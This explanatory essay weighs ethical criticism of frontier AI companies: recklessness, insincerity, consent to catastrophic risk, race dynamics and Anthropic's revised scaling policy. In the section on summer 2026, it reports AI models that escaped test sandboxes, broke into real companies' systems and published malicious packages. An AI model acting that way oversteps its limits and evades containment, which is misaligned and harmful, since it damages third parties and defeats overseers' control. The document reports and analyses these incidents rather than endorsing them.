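# Ethical criticism of frontier AI developers and its effect on safety efforts

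## What are AI developers accused of?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The five best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai compete with them. Leaders at all five except Meta have said publicly that the technology could kill vast numbers of people or even end human life, and their companies continue to build it. Much of the moral criticism of these companies starts from that fact, but critics disagree about whether the companies are endangering everyone or mostly exaggerating the danger.

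### How OpenAI and Anthropic began

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from donors. In its founding announcement, it promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and warned that human-level AI could badly damage society "if built or used incorrectly" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced a version in which the founders wanted AI to spread as widely "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". The missing word proves little about anybody's motives, and OpenAI's change of legal form mattered far more. In 2019, expecting to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, OpenAI set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up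 to a limit.

Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. A group of OpenAI's researchers later left and founded Anthropic in 2021. The Financial Times reported that year, citing two people who knew about the split, that it came from differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft deal. Matuschak quotes the report in *Anthropic AI*.

The new company, Anthropic, explained its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its founders thought that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within ten years, and that "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" to behave well reliably. They argued that safety researchers had to work on the largest models, because the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability and because some safety methods do not work on small models. They also acknowledged the objection that such research could speed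 up the arrival of the systems it is supposed to make safe, and Anthropic called its position "a balancing act".

Both companies therefore gave much the same reason for existing. They argued that powerful AI was probably coming, and that at least one leading developer should care more about a good outcome than about its own interest.

### The danger as the companies describe it

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Anthropic described two routes to it in 2023. The first is a technical failure in which a system more competent than human experts pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and its makers cannot tell in time. The company compared this to a chess novice being unable to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second is social. Rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies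 and the balance of power between states, and companies or governments racing one another could deploy untrustworthy systems. Developers also worry about misuse, above all people using AI to make biological weapons.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress accelerates as a result, would make all of this harder to manage. Analysts at Fudan University, summarising Anthropic's reasoning, explain that once AI can develop its own successors, the pace no longer depends on how fast human researchers work, and governments may have too little time to react. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the whole field might have to consider slowing down as it approached such systems.

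The clearest public acknowledgement of the danger came in May 2023, in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories did not promise to stop or slow down, so those who kept building AI broke no commitment, but they could no longer claim that they had never considered the risk.

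The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety and has called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It collected public remarks that company leaders made up to late 2025, and these remarks differ widely.

| Developer | Signatories of the 2023 statement | Remarks by leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah | Dario Amodei has spoken of threats to "the lives of millions of people" |
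| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive), co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, board member Adam D'Angelo | Altman warned in 2023 of "lights out for all of us"; in 2025 he expected the change to feel "impressive but manageable" |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), co-founder Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) | Hassabis compares AI to nuclear energy; Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said the biggest risk "could be missing out" |
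| Meta | None listed | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." |
| xAI | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu | Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent in 2024 |

Most of these companies also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its principle is that safeguards should be proportional to the risk, so more powerful models need stronger ones. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised twice in 2025 to cover dangers such as "rogue AI". The companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. At the time, Kaplan told an interviewer that unilateral commitments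 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported.

### Four accusations

Critics accuse the developers of recklessness, insincerity, self-serving politics and exaggeration. They tend to mix these accusations together in newspaper columns and on social media, but each rests on different facts and calls for a different answer.

Some critics accuse AI developers of recklessness, meaning that they knowingly impose a grave risk on everyone, including billions of people who never agreed to it and cannot opt out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The accusation gets much of its force from what people inside the companies believe. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of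 AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. That figure is one employee's guess, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Companies must by law disclose what might hurt shareholders, and their lawyers have good reason to list remote possibilities, so the filing is not a forecast. But Anthropic cannot now claim that it was unaware of the danger.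 To answer the charge of recklessness, a developer has to show either that the risk is small or that its own work makes the risk smaller.

Some critics accuse AI developers of insincerity, meaning that they say one thing and do, or privately believe, another. Critics can make this accusation by comparing a company's words with its conduct, without knowing how dangerous AI is. OpenAI's move from a non-profit to a company with investors is a standard example. Critics can also judge Anthropic against its own 2023 statement that it should always act as if the safety problem might turn out to be unsolvable, unless it had enough evidence to the contrary.

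Such comparisons are hard to interpret. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world, and ten years later he wrote that society is resilient and adapts quickly. He may have sincerely changed his mind. People within a large organisation can also hold different opinions. When Hassabis emphasises the dangers and Pichai emphasises the downside of missing out, the most likely explanation is that they disagree. To prove insincerity, a critic needs further evidence, such as a promise that a company quietly dropped or internal messages that contradict its public statements.

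The accusation of self-serving politics is that developers lobby for laws that suit their business and present them as laws that protect the public. In 2023 Altman urged American senators to introduce federal licences and outside audits for AI, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in the field. A suspicious observer can see self-interest in both positions, since licences burden a start-up more than a rich company, while having no approval requirement lets the rich company release its products sooner.

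A charge that could be made against any position a company takes is not very informative. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals, and whether it still supports them when a legislature is about to pass them. Amodei's call for compulsory government vetting of the most advanced systems has a mixed result on this test. Vetting would delay Anthropic's products, but also its competitors', and a company that already runs many safety tests would probably find it easiest to comply.

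### The summer of 2026 and the charge of exaggeration

Two disclosures in July 2026 sharpened the argument. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, in an environment without direct internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then took the test answers from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved, tightened its controls, brought in outside investigators and paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude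 models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment at an outside testing partner gave it to them. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and another continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests and began notifying the organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and added monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen. The same report says that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

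Observers drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face break-in. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took it as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more struck by OpenAI's need for money before its share sale. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Thickstun says OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, and investors hear "a story of how powerful their language models are". Other sceptics added that OpenAI's own staff had turned off some of the safeguards, so the result should have surprised nobody.

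Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to sell their products. Others say only that the danger is exaggerated, without making a claim about motive. LeCun thought it was too early to fear superintelligence when nobody had even a rough design for a machine smarter than a house cat, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke of a "moral panic". Both spoke before test models broke into real companies' servers. Those break-ins are far less serious than human extinction, but they make it hard to argue that there is nothing to worry about yet.

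The evidence on motive is mixed. Altman and Musk were warning about AI before OpenAI had a product to sell, although the warnings may have helped to attract its first billion dollars in pledges. Altman also became more reassuring as OpenAI's business grew, the opposite of what one would expect if alarm were mainly a sales technique. Anthropic fits that theory better. In the letter to prospective shareholders that accompanies its filing, the founders say the company exists "in large part" to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, which makes danger part of the reason to invest.

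The accusation that AI developers exaggerate the dangers of their technology is hard to reconcile with the accusation that they are reckless. If their talk of catastrophe is a sales pitch, they are misleading customers and investors but not risking anyone's life. The charge of recklessness assumes that their warnings are accurate and faults them for carrying on regardless. People who make one accusation therefore often reject the other. Coxon insisted that his fears were no "marketing stunt". LeCun could hardly accuse Anthropic of risking human extinction, since he thinks no such risk exists.

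A critic can consistently say that a company overstates the chance of extinction and is careless about smaller harms, such as break-ins at other firms. A critic can also say that the companies sincerely overestimated the danger and are still to blame, just as a man who fires a gun at someone is to blame if he believed it was loaded, even if it wasn't. But this second argument assumes that the companies believe their own warnings, so a critic who makes it can't also call those warnings a marketing trick.

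The remaining questions are whether the accusations are sound and whether making them in public does any good. The answer to one does not settle the other, because a true accusation might drive the most cautious people out of a company, and a weak one might still shame it into better testing.

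## Can it be right to build something you think could kill everyone?

The charge of recklessness amounts to a moral argument with four premises:

1. The people who build frontier AI believe there is a real chance that it will cause a catastrophe.
2. The people exposed to this risk have not consented to it.
3. The builders gain the most from taking it.
4. Nobody may impose such a grave risk on others without their consent and mainly for personal gain.

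If all four are true, the companies are doing wrong, however good their intentions.

### How large the risk is and who gains

Some company leaders have said roughly how large they think the risk is. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, a phrase that also covers disasters short of extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expects people to rally against the danger as it grows. Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that any more exact figure would be a guess.

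Not every developer has conceded as much. xAI publishes nothing about extreme risks as a company, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), despite Musk's own warnings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that LeCun thinks AI is much less likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who guesses that the chance is 10 to 20 per cent but says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

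The moral argument doesn't require an exact probability of catastrophe. Hansson (2004) reports in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people who propose a limit of concern for deadly risks usually choose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A developer who put the chance of catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000 would still be taking a risk ten times the highest of these limits. Risks below such a limit are treated as too small to worry about. A risk above it may still be acceptable, but someone has to justify it.

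The claim that the builders gain the most is easier to dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic sees a $30 trillion market for its products. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its founders will also keep control of the company through a special class of share. Few of the people at risk will ever own a share. But a patient whose life is saved by an AI-designed drug gains more than most shareholders do, and the builders would die in an extinction like everyone else. Sharing the risk still does not give them permission to endanger other people, any more than it does for a drunk driver.

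### Consent, compensation and benefits

People impose small risks on one another all the time without asking. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm has to be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. If the answer were zero, nobody could drive through a town, because driving slightly raises the residents' chance of dying. Requiring every resident's actual consent would have the same effect, since any one of them could veto all traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk therefore suggests that people have a right against exposure to risk but that other considerations can override it, which leaves the hard question of when they do.

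Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid it and finds serious practical problems with both. The first is to hold that only risks above a certain size violate rights. Nozick had already objected that such a threshold has no obvious place in a tradition that treats stealing a pin as a violation of someone's rights. The second is to let people infringe the right against risk imposition if they compensate those affected.

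The problem of paralysis does little to help AI developers, because it concerns tiny risks like those of driving. It is hard to imagine a threshold that would permit a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and still rule anything out. Developers can appeal instead to Steigleder's (2012) argument in *Risk and Rights* that the rights of people who impose risks count too, since banning a risky activity restricts their freedom. That is a good reason to let a chemist run an experiment that slightly endangers the neighbours, but it would take an extraordinary freedom to outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth.

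Societies usually permit useful but dangerous activities by requiring compensation for the people they harm. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, expects compensation to play a very important part in any compromise between banning such activities and leaving their victims with nothing. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Compensation for a lesser catastrophe that killed a million people could exceed any company's assets, and the dead could not receive it. A company could instead compensate people in advance with a share of its gains, which would at least weaken the complaint that its owners profit from endangering everyone else.

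Hansson proposes that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving passes this test because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads. Frontier AI does worse because a farmer in Peru poses no comparable danger to Anthropic or OpenAI. The exchange is therefore fair only if the farmer benefits enough from AI.

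It is also not enough for a company to show that the expected benefits to humanity exceed the expected harms. Hansson points out that such sums let a gain for one person cancel out a danger to another. They also work best for events that happen often. A government that makes seat belts compulsory can be confident of saving lives because, over thousands of crashes, the actual result will be close to the expected one. No such averaging is possible for an event that would happen only once and end human life.

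Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the danger of superintelligence, has nevertheless argued that its benefits could justify a very large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive is going to die and superintelligence might cure ageing. For someone who has 40 years left and would live another 1,400 if all went well, a gamble on superintelligence increases expected years of life as long as the chance of death is below about 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom's simplest model has a similar limit. In his more complicated models, which give less weight to very distant years and more to the worst-off, a high risk is still often worth accepting.

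This calculation concerns the interests of people alive today. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for online discussion says that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement, including the aim of keeping humanity's risk as low as possible. The Swedish mathematician Häggström calls the case for rushing ahead "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery also raises an objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Many patients would refuse, and would be entitled to refuse, a 25 per cent chance of dying next year in exchange for a very long life.

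Contractualists think an action is right only if one can justify it to each person it affects, but they disagree about when the justification has to hold. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) contrasts justifying a risk to people beforehand with justifying it to those who turn out to be its victims. Bostrom's argument could at best satisfy people beforehand, since hearing that the gamble was good on average would be no use to someone dying in an engineered pandemic.

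In practice, governments consent to risks on their citizens' behalf. They license nuclear power stations, for instance, without asking every neighbour. Karpf's main complaint about Amodei is that he and a few other executives are making a decision that does not belong to them. Amodei has asked for a law that would let a government stop dangerous training. Such a law would only partly meet the complaint, because the American Congress represents only Americans and the danger is to everyone.

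### The companies' defence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on choices, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like throwing dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that a developer's safeguards determine whether a criminal can use its model to make a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the risks can be "very small" with the right choices.

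A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland gives some support to the idea that precautions matter. The 272 researchers surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12 per cent with efforts to reduce the risk, and above 20 per cent without them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, so most of the scenarios are far milder than extinction. These estimates are also opinions, and 12 per cent is not very small. Anthropic concedes in its share prospectus that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, Ortutay reports, in which case good choices might come too late.

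The defence also depends on what would happen if a careful company stepped aside. The replaceability argument is that somebody else would do the same work, perhaps less carefully, so stepping aside would leave the public no safer. Several American and Chinese companies can now train advanced models, and investors could easily fund another. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would move to OpenAI or Google within weeks. On this view, a company is imposing on the public only the difference its presence makes to the risk of AI, not the whole risk.

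This is a good argument about consequences, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that the others would go just as fast without the company, when a leading developer's products also show rivals what is possible and frighten them into spending more. And all the companies can use it at once. If each of five companies says that the other four would carry on regardless, none of them ever has a reason to stop, even if all five would prefer to stop together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the race to recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company, Fortune (2026) reports. A company that relies on replaceability therefore has a particular duty to support such rules, because they would remove its excuse. (The argument works differently for an individual employee, whose departure changes much less.)

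Anthropic also claims to improve its rivals, an effect Amodei calls a race to the top. He says that other companies can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension", because being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals and also speeds up the field.

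Amodei's other reason for refusing to stop is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei imagines a dictator using a data centre with the equivalent of 50 million geniuses to dominate the world. Anyone who takes AI's power seriously has to take this possibility seriously too. It is a reason for democracies to stay ahead of China, but American companies could do that and still agree to slow down together until their lead was nearly gone. It is a much weaker reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to race each other.

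Another reason to build AI is its potential benefits. Amodei, a former biologist, went into AI in 2014 hoping to speed up cures for major diseases, including some that had affected his family. He also expects AI to reduce poverty. If he is right, delay will mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 per cent of the world's population. Even if AI could save all of them, a year's delay would be worth it, counting only people now alive, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. The medical benefits are therefore a strong reason to build AI eventually, but they do little to justify hurrying if the risk is anywhere near Amodei's own estimate.

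### Amodei's list of sacrifices

On 21 October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long post on X. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, as Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, reports. Amodei listed nine things that Anthropic had done in the past year for safety or the public good, at a cost to its business:

- It helped to pass SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version.
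- It put biological safeguards on its models so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.
- It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against their use for hacking. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them before that.
- Amodei published an essay calling for tougher AI policy. His proposals in June included compulsory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
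- It clashed with the US Department of War.
- It supported controls on exports of advanced chips.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic has described itself as the only frontier developer with such a restriction.
- It published long reports on its models and their risks.
- It contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Some of these decisions set Anthropic back. Amodei says that the Mythos delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and by October Anthropic was warning that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions hurt the company considerably but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. Export controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so that example is weaker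 evidence of sacrifice.

Calvin's own list included Anthropic's chip design team, its $500 billion of deals for computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. He also criticised the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, a weaker compliance policy alongside it, a letter to Congress that played down Claude's break-ins, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei said Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better, and took responsibility for them. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and called the chips, computing deals and research spending ordinary business.

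That last answer doesn't address the objection. A frontier company speeds up a race through its ordinary business, and it can make real sacrifices for safety and still do more harm than good.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent without a certain company. The company's safety work, including what its rivals copy, removes 3 percentage points. Its effect on the race adds x points, because rivals spend more to keep up and everyone has less time for safety research. If the company enters, the total risk is 17 + x per cent.

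| Points added by the race (x) | Total risk if the company enters | Compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2 points lower |
| 3 | 20% | No difference |
| 5 | 22% | 2 points higher |

Entering lowers the risk only if x is below 3. Most of Amodei's list is evidence about the 3 points, and Calvin's complaints about chips and computing power are evidence about x. Nobody has measured either number. By Amodei's account, both grow as a company moves into the lead, so a company could have been right to enter as a small startup in 2021 and be wrong to stay in front as the market leader in 2026.

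Now suppose that x is 1, so that the company really does lower the risk from 20 per cent to 18. Everyone is safer, but that doesn't mean everyone would have agreed. Anyone limited to those two risks would choose the lower one, but nobody offered people that choice, and many of them would rather that no company built the technology at all. One company cannot give them that option by itself. It can still campaign for it, or treat the risk as something it needs the public's permission to impose.

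It also matters who causes the harm. Suppose 5 of the 18 points come from the company's own models and 13 from its rivals'. The company has lowered the total, but there is now a 1 in 20 chance that its own product kills everyone. Somebody who cares only about outcomes will think this irrelevant, but on a rights-based view it is serious, just as a doctor may not operate on a patient without permission merely because a worse doctor is about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a moral judgement of risk should consider who contributes to it, how and with what intentions. So even if the calculation shows that a company did some good, it doesn't show that the company had the right to act.

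### Why a race can make everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition might raise the risk. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

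A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams do not know how capable anyone is, themselves included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ on average. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut has made a disaster more likely, at an average cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

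s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if μ is at least e × n. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

More teams and more hostility both make a disaster more likely, and so can more information. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know exactly how capable they both are, the average risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival risks losing its lead if it is careful.

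As an exception to the rule about numbers, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ set to 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

The model leaves out Anthropic's main argument in its own favour. Teams in the model cannot copy one another's safety methods, and precautions always slow a team down. If a company found a precaution that barely slowed it down, published it and persuaded its rivals to adopt it, everyone could become safer without anyone falling behind. So the model does not refute the race to the top, but it does explain why a careful company would be drawn into moving fast. In the model, only the winner's safety counts,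 and a careful team can win only if it is more capable than the others. Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in it is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### What if every company thinks it is the most careful?

OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, set out to be more careful than the rest of the field. The two companies cannot both be the most careful, and each new company has added a competitor to the field.

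A small error could do a lot of damage if several companies make it. With the same invented numbers, five companies might each expect to remove 3 points of risk through safety work and add 1 by intensifying the race, for a net reduction of 2 points. If they are right about their safety work but each adds 4 points instead of 1, each company raises the risk by 1 point. Together they raise it from 20 to 25 per cent.

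Founders of frontier AI companies are more likely than other people to have overestimated the good their company would do, because people who conclude that their company would do harm don't found one. Founders' fortunes and reputations also give them a stake in believing that the company does good.

This does not prove that any particular company is wrong. One of them is probably the most careful, and it may be careful enough to lower the risk. But its own confidence is poor evidence of that, since its less careful rivals may be just as confident. Better evidence would come from outsiders with access to the company's records, or from rivals that demonstrably changed their practices because of it. Amodei has called for independent evaluators to work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to admit some. These evaluators can check how carefully a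 company works, but they will find it much harder to check how much its existence has sped up the others.

### Can the risk be made very small?

A company that lowers the risk from 20 to 18 per cent still leaves an enormous risk, so a lot depends on Amodei's claim that good choices could make it very small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with him about how long that would take, and argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would require many years of slowdown. The group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI to help them.

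The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China. If it slowed down alone for as long as the group thinks necessary, China would overtake it, so Lifland concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement. Like Amodei, he fears losing to China, but he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

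Amodei favours slowing down and wants the United States to work with China on safety. He proposes that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has also delayed its next big training run. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a slightly slower car will still reach the edge.

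Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland objects that it might be possible to build AI safely, but not in the time that a race allows. A careful company with a short lead might manage it if making AI safe takes a year or two. If it takes ten years, no company can do it by being careful on its own, and a careful company could best use its influence to help bring about an agreement that stops the race.

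## Do the companies mean what they say about safety?

Readers can judge Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop building unsafe AI partly by what happened to earlier promises. Some disappointments are worse than others, though critics tend to call them all broken promises. A company breaks a promise when it acts against a commitment still in force. It may instead change the commitment openly, before having to act on it, and explain why. Or it may never have made the commitment but let people believe it had, which is hard to prove and can be just as misleading.

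### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude was then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made a catastrophic attack substantially easier, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It would then need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic (2023) promised in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

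Anthropic allowed itself an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. In a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", it wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors. In the announcement, Anthropic called the commitments "our current best guess". It was less tentative at the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, where it said that if a system showed certain dangerous abilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until safeguards were in place.

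Anthropic still described the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "a public commitment", but added a clause about rivals. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own systems, and press the American government to act.

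Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

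Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, or strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have one have dangerous models under control. It will judge for itself whether either condition is met, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could already do.

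In its official explanation, Anthropic (2026) says that tests were much less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But these results did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial produced ambiguous results. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company also probably could not implement some of the safeguards that more powerful models would need. The research institute RAND had judged it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so weakly that compliance was easy, but chose to admit the problem instead.

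Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave a further reason. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. This is more troubling than the official explanation, because a rule designed to make Anthropic careful had given it a motive to underestimate danger.

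After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* that experts thought the models might have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy called for a temporary halt. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. But OpenAI also decides whether its models have reached that category, and any company that judges its own models this way has a conflict of interest.

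Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained or released a model in violation of its pause rule while the rule was in force. The lapses it admitted in 2024 were minor, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then changed the rule publicly, before the rule had required it to stop.

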